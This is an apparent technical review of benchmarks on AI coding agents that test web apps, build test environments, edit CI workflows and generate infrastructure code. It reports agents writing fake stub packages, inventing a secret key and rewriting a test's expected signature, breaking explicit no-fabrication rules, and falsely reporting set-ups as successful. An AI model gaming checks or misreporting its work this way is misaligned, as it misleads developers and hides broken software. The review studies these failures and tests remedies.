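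Each tester received a description and a screenshot of the application, and explored it by writing Playwright code. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 42.6 out of 100 for finding known bugs. It flagged 94% of the faulty applications as faulty, but also 12 of the 23 with no known bugs. The 94% means little, because a tester that flagged every application without opening it would catch all the faulty ones and be right 77% of the time, since that is the share of applications that are faulty. GPT-5.4 also flagged 94% of the faulty applications, but scored only 17.6 for finding the bugs in them.

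The 42.6 is an average over applications, and an application with no known bugs earns full marks if the tester reports nothing and zero otherwise. A tester that never reported anything would therefore score 22.5, more than GPT-5.4 did. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.7 found, on average, about 41% of the known bugs in the applications that had any.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 test in two other ways.

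| How the model tested | Score for finding known bugs | Score for reports that match a known bug |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that drives the browser | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| Using the mouse and keyboard | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Reading the source code only | 35.9 | 10.6 |

The model had trouble locating things on the screen when it used the mouse and keyboard. It also needed 13.9 minutes per application, compared with 9.1 when it drove the browser with code, and the whole run cost $311 instead of $181. Code also lets an agent test states that are hard to reach by hand. In one game, a boss appears after two minutes of play. GPT-5.5 added a few lines to the page that let it move the game's clock forward, so it could test the boss fight without having to survive that long. An agent that does this should check that a player could also reach the state in which it found a bug.

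The model scored lower at finding known bugs when it reviewed code than when it used the browser, but only because its code reviews reported bugs in all 23 applications that have no known bugs, and so scored zero on them. In the applications with known bugs, the published figures imply that it found about 46% of them by reading the code and about 41% through the browser. But most of its reports from code review matched no known bug. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model was reporting faults that don't occur when the application runs. That is probably true of most of these reports, but some could describe real bugs missing from the list of known bugs, because the list came from people and agents who had used the running applications.

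Agents also found a substantial number of bugs that human testers had missed, and the researchers added these to the list. So an agent that misses more than half of the bugs can still be worth running after a person has tested the application.

### Seeing a fault and explaining it away

Agents missed some of the bugs in CATTest because they reached the fault and accepted it as normal. One application is a countdown clock with flipping cards, and a styling error makes each card show two digits on top of each other. Claude Opus 4.7 counted twice as many digits as expected. It concluded that it had caught the cards in the middle of a flip, confirmed that the cards did flip, and reported no bugs.

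The same model made the opposite mistake on a gardening shop with no known bugs. It reported as bugs that the cart didn't empty as soon as an order went through and that stock didn't fall after a sale, although the shop's description required neither. It reported the unchanged stock despite noting that it might be deliberate. The model relied on general expectations about how shops work, which also let an agent notice constraints that a description leaves out.

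A description of the application helps agents find bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 40.6 for finding known bugs over five runs with the description, and scored 27.2 without it.

*GUITestScape*, a May 2026 study of mobile apps, scores agents separately on triggering defects and detecting them. Claude Code scored 92.5 for triggering but 69.4 for detecting. Adding a separate component to judge what had happened improved detection for every agent tested. This suggests that developers can improve how an agent judges results without changing how it navigates an app.

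### What CATTest says about Claude testing Claude's code

Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the top two scores on applications that Claude had written, at 42.6 and 41.6, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 39.4. These scores alone are not enough to conclude that a model family is especially good at testing its own work, or even that it is no worse than others.

The order of the top three models could be chance, because their scores are close and Claude Opus 4.7's score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over five runs. Part of Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 comes from applications without known bugs, where it more often reported no bugs. The published figures imply that each of these two models found about 38% of the known bugs in the faulty applications.

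A bigger problem is that Claude wrote the applications and helped build the bug list on which it was then tested. After people had tested the applications, eight models looked for more bugs, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 then examined the source code, alongside human annotators, to help decide whether each reported bug was real.

This could favour the models that helped make the list, because they will probably find the same bugs again. But helping didn't guarantee a good score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite helped and scored 20.9, while Qwen3.6-27B didn't and scored 33.6. A bug that Claude tends to overlook could still reach the list if a person or another company's model noticed it. If nobody did, missing it doesn't lower Claude's score, even though such bugs matter most for judging whether a model can check its own work.

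Hong and colleagues chose a strong model to write the applications because weaker ones often produced programs that didn't start, which any tester would reject. They also argue that missing a known bug shows a weakness in the tester, whoever wrote the code. Both points are fair if the aim is to rank testers. To find out whether Claude is worse at testing Claude's code, researchers would need to run the same testers on applications written by several models and check whether each tester does worse on code from its own model family.

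CATTest also leaves out many of the mistakes that a shared misreading of the request would cause. Testers work from a description that Claude wrote along with the code, not from the original request, and they are instructed to accept differences from that description if the application works properly. An application that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing is therefore treated as having no bug.

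The benchmark does show that a model can usefully test its own work through the browser. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than a third of the known bugs in applications it had written. It had not been allowed to run the applications while writing them, so some of the bugs it found may have been obvious from any look at the running page.

### Bugs that people found and fixed

The best evidence on real bugs comes from *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which took 200 bugs that developers had fixed in 200 open-source web applications and restored the code from before each fix. An agent received the code, the running application, a browser and one sentence naming an area to check, such as board sharing in the project tool Focalboard. It had to find and repair the bug. Another agent then followed written steps in the browser to check whether the bug was gone and nearby features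 still worked.

Grok 4.6 did best of the 15 agents, succeeding on 59.0% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on 56.5%. When five of the weaker agents were given a description of the bug, their success rates rose from between 35.0% and 51.5% to about 96%, so they could repair nearly all the bugs once they knew what was wrong.

Yao and colleagues had a model read the records of 14 agents to see where they failed. On average, the agents reached the faulty feature in 75% of runs, identified the faulty behaviour in 50%, found the cause in 44% and repaired the bug in 41%. The biggest drop came between reaching the feature and noticing the fault, either because the agent never did what triggers the bug or because it saw the result and didn't report it as wrong.

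In Focalboard, for example, a board that one user shares with another should appear in the second user's sidebar, but it doesn't. All four agents that the researchers examined closely saw the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognised the bug and fixed it, while GPT-6 Astra moved on to other problems. Claude Opus 5 decided that the behaviour was intended because the project's existing unit tests didn't require the sidebar to change. Those tests had been written for code that contained the bug.

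Agents also rarely opened the browser unless told to. When the researchers removed the instruction to use it, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the browser on 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. Instead, they read the code, ran commands and sent requests directly to the server. GLM 5.3's success rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 42.0% to 39.5%. The browser therefore helped GLM 5.3 much more, and some of the bugs behind the 59.0% may not have needed it. Developers who want an agent to test an application through the browser, as a user would, should still tell it to.

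The 59.0% probably overstates how many bugs an agent would find in a new application. The request already pointed to the right area, and the researchers chose bugs that any user would recognize as bugs. Models may also have memorized some of the fixes in training, since the projects are public and widely used. The score measures only recall, because each task counts just one bug and false alarms carry no penalty.

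Precision is hard to measure on real software because nobody has a complete list of its bugs. *PROBE* (October 2026) compares what agents find by reading code with the bugs that a project's maintainers fixed. In five projects, Claude Opus 5 found 21.2% of 755 known bugs, and only 10.0% of its 1,707 findings matched one. The rest could be false alarms or real bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and someone has to examine them to tell which.

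## How agents build test environments, and what counts as a working one

An application needs a test environment before an agent can test it. Agents now build these environments too, and they often decide whether one is finished by running the project's tests, which also check the code.

### How an environment can turn a failure into a pass

Suppose the booking site uses a company package called `roomcal` to decide whether a room is free, and the agent building the test environment can't download it. Every test fails, so the agent writes its own `roomcal`, which accepts the first booking of a room and refuses all later ones. A stand-in like this, with the right names but little of the real behaviour, is called a *stub*. The test that checks whether the site refuses a 10:30 booking when the room is taken from 10:00 to 11:00 now passes, but no code has compared the times, and the site would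 also refuse a booking at 15:00.

Programmers often use stubs on purpose, for example so that a test doesn't charge a real credit card. This is fine when the stub replaces something the test isn't about and the team knows it's there. But the agent's `roomcal` replaces the thing the test is supposed to check.

A test run can also pass without any stub when packages are missing. In pytest, a common testing tool for Python, tests can be written to skip when a package they need is missing. A run with 12 passes and 40 skips counts as a success, just like a run with 52 passes.

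The tests may even run on the wrong code. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) describes another system for setting up projects, which has a rule against installing the published package with the same name as the project. If an agent did that, the tests could run on an older release and pass even if the new code is broken.

### Repo2Run's loop

Many of these systems use Docker, which runs programs in *containers*, isolated environments with their own files and packages. A container starts from an *image*, a saved copy of those files and packages. A *Dockerfile* lists the commands that build an image, so other people can recreate the same environment.

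Hu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Repo2Run*, describe an agent that sets up Python projects and writes a Dockerfile for each. It works in a loop:

1. It inspects the project's files and the packages already in the container.
2. It installs missing packages from a waiting list.
3. It runs the tests with pytest and reads the errors.
4. If a command fails, the harness rolls the container back to a snapshot from just before that command.
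5. Once the tests run, a program turns the successful commands into a Dockerfile.

The rollback is there because a failed command can still change the system. For example, `pip install cupy` fails on a machine without the right graphics software, but leaves `fastrlock` and `numpy` installed. The tests might then pass only because of those packages, which the Dockerfile couldn't recreate because including a failing command would stop the build. Hu and colleagues list 30 packages whose failed installation leaves something behind.

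An ordinary program writes the Dockerfile because only 82 of 420 Dockerfiles worked when the researchers asked the model to write them. All 420 worked when the program wrote them. The program also replaces version ranges with exact versions, for example changing "at least 1.0 but below 2.0" to "1.5.1", so someone who rebuilds the environment months later should get the same packages.

Repo2Run is not allowed to edit or delete the project's test files. It may edit other code, for example to fix a syntax error, and the Dockerfile then includes the edit. Hu and colleagues say such edits are rare, but a team should check for them, because the tests then run on code that differs slightly from what the team wrote.

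Repo2Run, running on GPT-4o, built an environment that could run the tests for 361 of the 420 projects (86.0%). This figure includes projects whose tests ran but failed. In a random sample of 50 projects, all tests passed in only 17, and at least half passed in 31.

Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that tests also fail because of bugs in the code or the tests. This is reasonable, because a faithful environment for a broken project should produce failing tests, and an agent that had to make every test pass would be under pressure to hide those failures. But a measure that accepts any result doesn't distinguish a broken project from a broken environment, so somebody has to find out why each test failed.

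### SetupX's verifier, prosecutor and judge

Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SetupX*, make the cause of a failure part of their definition of a working environment. Let *F* be everything that the project says it can do, including its tests and the commands in its documentation. Let *C* be the set of failures caused by the set-up. An environment *E* is valid if other people can recreate it as a container image, and if

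*Run(f, E)* ∉ *C* for every *f* in *F*.

A test may therefore fail in a valid environment, as long as the project is to blame.

SetupX uses one agent to set up the environment and three to check it. The set-up agent can take snapshots, undo several steps at once, and look up fixes that worked on other projects. When it judges the environment ready, it calls a *verifier*, which works in the same container but may not install packages, change settings or edit the project. The verifier runs the tests and separates failures caused by the set-up from those caused by the project.

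After the set-up agent finishes, a *prosecutor* looks for faults. It reads the record of the set-up agent's actions, imports the main packages, tries some of the commands in the project's instructions, and runs the tests. The prosecutor's own instructions include "when in doubt, prosecute". For each charge, a *judge* runs one or two commands of its own. It dismisses charges that concern optional packages or outside causes. The set-up fails if the judge upholds any charge.

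This is a sensible way to get rid of false alarms, because the prosecutor can charge freely and the judge can throw out weak charges. It does less to catch missed faults, since the judge reviews only what the prosecutor charges. In the main experiments, Qwen3.5-Plus played every role. The verifier, prosecutor and judge have different instructions from the set-up agent, but a mistake the model tends to make could get past all of them.

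Under this procedure, with both systems using Qwen3.5-Plus, SetupX succeeded on 92 of 100 Python projects and Claude Code succeeded on 73. SetupX's stored fixes explain part of the lead, because without them it succeeded on 82. The comparison probably favours SetupX somewhat, since its set-up agent can call a verifier that checks for much the same faults as the final audit. With Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Qwen3.5-Plus, SetupX still succeeded on 92 projects but cost about ten times as much to run.

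The definition also doesn't rule out fake packages. If an agent replaces `roomcal` with a stub and the tests pass, no failure occurs, so there is nothing to put in *C* and the environment counts as valid.

### Five standards of success

Researchers mean quite different things when they say that an environment works. The table lists five standards, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Standard | What the check does | What can still be wrong |
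|---|---|---|
| Imports resolve | Looks for every package that the code mentions, without running the code | A package is there but crashes when the code loads it |
| Tests are collected | Loads the test files and lists the tests in them | No test has run, and the database may be off |
| Tests run | Runs the tests and accepts any result | Every test may fail |
| Tests pass | Requires the tests to succeed | The passes may come from a stub, or most tests may have been skipped |
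| The documented task works | Does what the project is for and checks the output | Other tasks may fail |

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) uses the weakest standard for Python. For its 329 Python projects, a program called pyright reads the code and counts the imports that it can't match to an installed package. For its 665 Java and Kotlin projects, the benchmark checks whether the code compiles. These checks are practical to run on hundreds of projects, but Eliseeva and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can miss problems that appear only when the code runs.

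The check can also be too strict. When experts wrote set-up scripts for 30 of the Python projects, a third of the scripts still left imports missing. Either some of the projects cannot be set up completely, or the check rejects environments that an expert would accept.

Zhou and colleagues tested how reliable the import check is. They ran EnvBench's own set-up tool on their 100 projects, and 90% passed pyright. They report that only 38% passed when the prosecutor imported the packages inside the container. Import failures may not explain the whole gap, because 38% is also the tool's pass rate under the full procedure, which includes tests and documented commands. Either way, if the judge was right, the set-up caused a fault in more than half of the environments that passed pyright.

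Collecting tests is a slightly better check because it loads the test files and much of the code they import. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, points out that the released version of Repo2Run uses this check to decide when the set-up is complete. The check would accept the booking site with its database switched off, as long as the test files load.

### When agents stop too early

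The strongest standard also takes the most work, because somebody has to decide for each project what it should be able to do. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this for 51 pieces of research software. An agent gets a paper, its code and an almost empty machine. After the agent stops, a hidden program runs a small version of an experiment from the paper and checks the output. The researchers first confirmed that their own set-up passed this check for all 51.

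Five models made 255 attempts, and 181 failed. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks, and the worst, GPT-5.4-Mini, on 7.8%. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are dated, but how the agents failed is still instructive. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own before it ran out of time or steps.

Each of the 102 agents had to write a short report on its set-up. In these reports, 60 agents claimed success and 32 said that the set-up was only partly done. The agents that admitted to an incomplete set-up failed at the task, but the 60 claims of success are more worrying because they would have misled a team that relied on them into believing that the software worked.

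In 86 of the 102 cases, the agents had run a real part of the software. In the other 16, they had only done something shallow, such as importing a package or printing a help message. For AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a small test around a toy model. The test passed, and the agent reported success. The hidden check then ran the project's own training script on 64 examples. The script crashed because the `huggingface_hub` package, which the toy test didn't need, was missing.

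As with the 10:00 booking, the test was too easy to reveal the fault. A general check for crashes and missing packages would not have been enough either, because 99 of the 181 failed runs passed such a check and failed only the check written for the task.

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the test be able to fail, which the five standards do not. The benchmark has 334 reported problems from 40 projects in nine languages. An agent receives the faulty code, a description of the problem and the correct fix. It must build an environment and write a test script that fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code.

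The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, managed this in 37.7% of cases. Averaged over the models, attempts ended as follows when they used SWE-Builder, a system in which four agents work together:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The script fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code | 30.6% |
| The environment doesn't build | 36.1% |
| The agent produces no usable test script | 18.1% |
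| The script passes on the faulty code | 12.7% |
| The script can't run because something is missing | 2.6% |

In the first two kinds of failure, the agent doesn't submit an answer, so people at least know that it failed. But the agents submitted the scripts that pass on faulty code as finished work, and these false passes make up more than a quarter of all submissions. A person who tried only the fixed code would see the environment build and the test pass.

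Running a test on both the buggy and the correct version of the code catches these cases with little effort. A team can do this with an old bug that has been fixed, but it may not have a correct version if its agent has just written a new application.

Model developers want many thousands of environments to train and test coding agents, too many for people to inspect each one. *Change2Task* (2026) lists SWE-Universe and daVinci-Env among the systems that build them at scale, using specialised builders that verify their own work. How far these environments can be trusted depends on how strict the verification is. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes a system where a separate agent accepts a build if most tests pass, including those of the core functions. People examined 100 builds the agent had accepted and found only two incomplete.

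Fu and colleagues got much worse results from RepoLaunch. It submitted answers in 22.4% of cases, but only 8.9% of cases met their standard. The two results are compatible because the people who examined the 100 builds checked whether the software had been built, while Fu and colleagues also required a test that could detect a particular bug. Developers who train an agent on such environments need evidence that the tests can detect bugs, or they may reward the agent for code that doesn't work.

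### What agents do when no set-up can work

The tasks in these benchmarks can all be completed. Matter, in a student report from Uppsala University dated November 2026, instead gave agents projects that nobody could set up honestly, because each needed an invented package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. One package was on a private server that required a password, another was on a company network that the agent couldn't reach, a third was available only from a supplier after registration, and a fourth was on a server whose security certificate the agent's machine didn't trust.

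The tests couldn't pass without the package, so if they did pass, the agent must have invented a replacement or changed the tests. Matter calls this *fabrication* and counts it by running the tests on what the agent left behind, regardless of what the harness reported.

In early trials with four different models, agents in both Repo2Run and SetupX tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a stub in almost every run. Both systems mostly reported success. SetupX did so despite its additional checks, although Matter does not count the prosecutor's and judge's verdicts separately.

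#### An invented key

Matter also changed four real projects. In three, Matter removed a component that was still publicly available. SetupX found and restored it each time, so the agent didn't always fabricate when something was missing.

In the fourth, a chatbot framework called nonebot2, Matter added a test of a security check. The check compares the signature on an incoming message with one computed from a secret key, but the project didn't include the key. The agent searched for the key and tried to guess it, then invented one and wrote a package that supplied it. The real signature didn't match the invented key, so the agent also changed the expected signature in the test.

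After that, the test checked the agent's replacement package against the agent's replacement oracle, so it would have passed with any key. The agent was only supposed to prepare the environment, but SetupX's prompt contained no rule against replacing either one. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. Agents that write code sometimes alter tests in the same way.

#### Rules against fabrication

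Matter then added two sentences to SetupX's prompt, prohibiting the agent from replacing a missing package with its own version and telling it to report that the environment couldn't be set up. The agent fabricated a package in all 16 runs without the rule and in 15 of 24 runs with it. The difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.005), but the rule is a weak safeguard because it still failed in most runs. Of the other nine runs, the agent refused in only five and ran out of steps in four.

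The same rule had even less effect in a file of instructions for contributors, where agents still fabricated in 21 of 24 runs. Many agents never opened the file. When Matter showed agents the file at the start, they fabricated in 9 of 12 runs.

Some agents broke the rule after discussing it. One noted that it wasn't allowed to write a stub, tried to reach the server, and then decided that writing the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Such notes don't necessarily show why an agent acted as it did, but they are strong evidence that these agents had noticed the rule.

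#### A way to stop and report

Matter next built a small harness called MinimalSetupAgent to test remedies from research on agents that cheat in coding tasks. The agent could run commands and finish with an explanation, and some versions also had a tool for reporting a problem. The table shows how many of the 16 runs for each model involved fabrication.

| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
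|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also names replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The direct rule and the reporting tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither a reporting tool alone nor a general policy against cheating had any effect. Both models improved most when the instructions named the exact behaviour to avoid. Qwen3.5-Plus also needed an easy way to report failure. With only the direct rule, it fabricated in 3 runs and kept trying until it ran out of steps in the other 13. In the last version, which added that option, 15 of its 16 runs ended with a report of failure.

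The remedies didn't make the agents give up on tasks that were possible. Matter included a project with everything it needed, and the agents set it up in every run.

Getting the strongest remedy to work in the older systems took more than adding text to the prompt. SetupX fabricated in 15 of 16 runs without the remedy and in 7 with it. The number fell to 0 when Matter also replaced the text commands with native tool calls, a built-in way for models to request an action. Reporting a problem then worked like any other action. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still fabricated after that change. The fabrication stopped only when Matter replaced the prompt and removed a reminder, repeated after every step, to get the tests to pass. Matter made these two changes together, so either one may have been responsible.

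#### What 16 runs can establish

The large differences in these experiments, such as 16 of 16 against 0 of 16, are far too large to be due to chance, but the small ones are less certain. The differences between 0, 2 and 3 runs for Qwen3.5-Plus are not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the last version prevents fabrication better than the direct rule alone. An agent that fabricates in 17% of runs would have about a 5% chance of fabricating in none of 16.

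The 16 runs also cover only two models and two projects, with eight runs on each project. A different kind of missing package might produce other results. The counts also vary between experiments: with the rule in the prompt, all 12 runs fabricated in one test of SetupX, compared with 15 of 24 in the other. I trust the finding that agents readily fabricate under pressure to pass, and the direction of the remedies' effects, much more than any of the percentages.

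The counts also treat all fabrication alike, so an agent that writes a stub and clearly says so in its final explanation gets the same mark as one that hides it. If no rule forbids stubs, writing one and disclosing it could be reasonable, since programmers do the same when they lack access to a server. The harm comes when someone reads "tests pass" without knowing about the stub.

Some replacements are legitimate. DeployBench includes SILT, a 2011 storage system that relies on parts of a library that no longer exist. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line replacement that passes the work to a modern equivalent, and the experiment from the paper then ran correctly. The agent's `roomcal` would fail a comparable check because it doesn't do the real package's job. A rule against all replacements would have blocked the SILT repair too, so teams may prefer to require a person's approval for replacements.

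The system in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) replays its finished build script in a fresh environment to confirm that the result is reproducible. This catches leftovers from failed commands, but it doesn't expose a stub, because a script that creates a fake package will create it again. To find stubs, it is more useful to list where each installed package came from and look at any that the agent wrote.

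### Changes to CI files

Once a project has an environment, CI has to recreate it for every change. A configuration file specifies the system to use, the software to install and the commands to run. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, this file is called a *workflow*. Deleting one line from it can stop the tests from running, and changing one setting can let the run succeed even when the tests fail.

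Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) written by five coding agents. About 7% of the pull requests changed a CI configuration file. These files made up about 1.1% of all file changes, and nearly all of them were for GitHub Actions.

Maintainers accepted 67.8% of the agents' pull requests that changed CI files and 71.8% of their other pull requests. CI runs succeeded 75.6% of the time for the first group and 74.9% for the second. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code.

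*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a study of 61,837 runs, defines reliability as the share of runs that succeed. When a pull request changes a workflow, GitHub Actions normally runs the changed version, so an agent can raise its success rate by removing a failing test from the workflow. Nothing in the study suggests that agents often do this, but the success rate can't distinguish it from a real improvement.

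Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this problem a "circular verification failure". They looked at pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both the application and the files used to build, test or deploy it. About 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests changed both. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 56% of these were merged without a review, in a median time of under 31 minutes.

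Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to get a human review. Among outside contributors who couldn't change the project directly, the odds were 63.7% lower for agents. For example, if 73% of people's pull requests got a review, about 50% of agents' would. In one dataset, reviewed mixed changes took a median of about 13 hours longer to merge than similar changes to the application alone.

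The person who gave the agent the task may have read the change before merging it, even if no review was recorded. The data are more than a year old, and one of the two datasets lacks the file lists for about 95% of Claude Code's pull requests. But when an agent has changed the code, the tests and the workflow together, a passing run is weak evidence that the code works, and a person's review may be the only check independent of the agent.

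Soualhi and Suleiman recommend strict access controls for certain files, so an agent can't change a workflow without permission. Teams can also have CI compare the number of tests run and skipped with the previous run. If a pull request for a new button reduces the number of tests run from 52 to 12, somebody should find out why before merging it.

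## How agents write infrastructure code, and what each check on it shows

The booking site needs servers, storage and permissions in the cloud before it can go live. Agents can write the files that declare them, but trying out these files is riskier than running the site's own tests because it can change or delete real infrastructure.

### Declared state, plan and apply

Terraform, from the company HashiCorp, is a widely used tool for infrastructure as code. A Terraform file describes what should exist, and Terraform works out which changes would bring that about. Suppose the booking site exports its calendar every night, and the team asks an agent for private storage on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud. AWS stores files in *buckets*, and the agent might declare one like this:

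```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "exports" {
  bucket = "booking-exports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "exports" {
  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.exports.id
  block_public_acls       = true
  block_public_policy     = true
  ignore_public_acls      = true
  restrict_public_buckets = true
}
```

The `aws_s3_bucket` block declares the bucket itself. The longer block turns on the four AWS settings that together keep it from becoming public.

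Terraform works with AWS through a plug-in called a *provider*, which defines the resources and settings that a file can use and passes Terraform's requests to AWS. Terraform also keeps *state data*, a record of which real objects belong to which blocks.

The command `terraform plan` previews changes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the real objects, compares them with the files, and lists the actions that would make the objects match the files. For the new bucket, it lists two resources to create. If somebody later turns off `block_public_policy` by hand, the next plan includes turning it back on. An empty plan means only that the infrastructure matches the files, which may themselves be wrong.

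`terraform apply` makes a new plan, asks for confirmation and then carries the plan out. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* notes that users can tell Terraform to skip the confirmation. `terraform destroy` deletes all the infrastructure that Terraform manages through the current folder and workspace.

### Four properties of infrastructure code

An infrastructure file can be valid but fail to deploy, deploy without doing what someone asked for, or do what they asked for without being secure. Suppose a team wants a private storage bucket that keeps its exports for a year.

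| Property | Check | Who supplies the oracle | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is valid | A parser and a schema checker, such as `terraform validate` | HashiCorp for the syntax, the provider's developers for the settings | Another AWS customer already has a bucket called `booking-exports`, so AWS refuses to create this one |
| It deploys | A trial deployment | AWS, which accepts or rejects each request | The agent added a rule that deletes exports after 30 days |
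| It does what was asked | A comparison with the intent | Whoever wrote down what the team wanted | The bucket accepts unencrypted connections, which nobody thought to rule out |
| It is secure | A policy scanner | The people who wrote the scanner's rules | The scanner has no rule for some danger specific to this site |

Running `terraform plan` catches more errors than validating the file but fewer than deploying it. For example, a plan fails if a required value is missing, but it doesn't detect that someone else has already taken a storage bucket's name.

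The parser and AWS are independent of the agent, so they can't repeat its misreading of the request, but they can't detect it either, because they have no information about the request. If the request was to keep exports for a year, AWS will still accept a bucket that deletes them after 30 days. Only someone who knows about the one-year requirement can catch the error.

### DPIaC-Eval and IaCGen

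Zhang, Pan and colleagues measured all four properties in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025). Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services. Each task pairs a description in ordinary language with a file the researchers had deployed successfully.

Even published files with valid syntax often fail to deploy, as the researchers found when they built the benchmark. They collected about 900 files from AWS's own examples and other public sources. Of these, 465 were short enough and had valid syntax, but only 200 remained after deployment testing, and they had to repair some of those.

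The files are for CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool. CloudFormation can remove in one step everything a file created, which makes hundreds of trial deployments practical. A failed Terraform run can leave half-created resources that someone must clean up by hand.

The same team built IaCGen, a harness that lets a model correct its own files:

1. The model writes a file from the description.
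2. One program checks the formatting, and another checks the file against CloudFormation's schema.
3. If both accept the file, the harness deploys it in an AWS account with nothing else in it, then removes everything.
4. If any stage fails, the model revises the file and the checks start again.

The model's first two hints identify only the stage that failed. It then gets the full error messages for up to four more attempts at that stage. Each prompt also includes the whole conversation so far. When Claude 3.5 received only its latest file and error, it often repeated mistakes it had already fixed, and it needed 5.41 attempts on average instead of 4.55.

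The table gives the share of tasks for which each model produced a file that deployed.

| Model | First attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 64.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 66.7% | 92.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 39.0% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 55.2% |

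Zhang and colleagues also report that every model passed 90% within 25 attempts, and that both Claude models reached 98%. The models reached these higher figures with hints from a cloud engineer who could see the correct file, so the figures don't measure what an agent can do alone.

Feedback from trial deployments also helped in a later system. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) divided the work among several agents, one of which tried out the Terraform files in a sandbox. With GPT-5, the system scored 74.0 on the IaC-Eval benchmark, compared with 54.9 when GPT-5 looked up relevant examples instead. Without feedback from deployments, the system's score fell to 56.9.

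But pressure to deploy can also encourage guessing. The most common error in DPIaC-Eval, 14.7% of the total, was a setting with no value. Sometimes the model had left it blank for a good reason, such as when the request didn't say which email address should receive alerts. Some models then filled such gaps with arbitrary values. Code with an invented address may well deploy, but the alerts would go to the wrong place.

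### Files that deploy but miss the intent

To check whether the files matched what the tasks asked for, a cloud expert listed the resources and settings that 51 of the tasks required. On average, 58.8% of the models' final files had all the required resources, 40.5% had all the required settings, and 25.2% had both. The 25.2% figure isn't surprising, because IaCGen's automatic feedback covers formatting, schema and deployment errors. If a model leaves out a required resource and no error message mentions it, the feedback gives the model no reason to add it.

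*IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found similar gaps in Terraform files that passed technical validation. Nearly half of the errors in intent came from choosing the wrong kind of resource or misconfiguring one. Another 28.6% came from leaving something out, sometimes an entire resource.

A file can also fail an intent check because the check requires something that wasn't in the request. Jouini (2026) studied this in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, using 186 Terraform tasks from an updated version of IaC-Eval. Each file had to pass `terraform validate`, then `terraform plan`, and then a set of rules for what the task's author wanted. The rules run on Open Policy Agent, a free program that checks data against rules written in Rego.

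On its first attempt, GPT-5.4 passed all three checks on 62.4% of the tasks. GPT-4o passed on 41.4%. With access to documentation it reached 70.4%, and with up to three more attempts after seeing the errors, 84.4%. The extra attempts changed where it failed:

| GPT-4o with documentation | Fails validation | Fails at the plan | Fails the intent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 27 | 19 | 9 |
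| Up to four attempts | 8 | 7 | 14 |

More files failed the intent rules after repair because more files passed validation and were checked against those rules. A team that fixes validation errors should therefore expect more intent failures, even if the agent's understanding of the requests hasn't got worse.

When Jouini then showed GPT-4o the rules for each task, 11 of the 14 intent failures disappeared. In those 11 tasks, the rules had required labels that the requests hadn't mentioned, such as calling a bucket "example" inside the file. The other three failures came from mistakes in the benchmark, such as rules that contradicted each other. So none of the 14 is good evidence that GPT-4o misunderstood a request.

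The 25.2% in DPIaC-Eval may be too low for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues say that requests for infrastructure are often ambiguous, and their expert had to choose one interpretation of each. Some files that failed were probably reasonable readings of the request. Showing the agent the rules in advance only partly solves this, because the agent can then write a file that satisfies the rules but misses anything they leave out.

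### How scanners judge the security of generated files

A policy scanner compares a file with a list of rules, such as "a bucket must block public access". Zhang and colleagues ran the scanner Checkov on the files that had deployed. On average, 75.3% of the checks passed, but only 8.4% of the files passed every check that applied to them.

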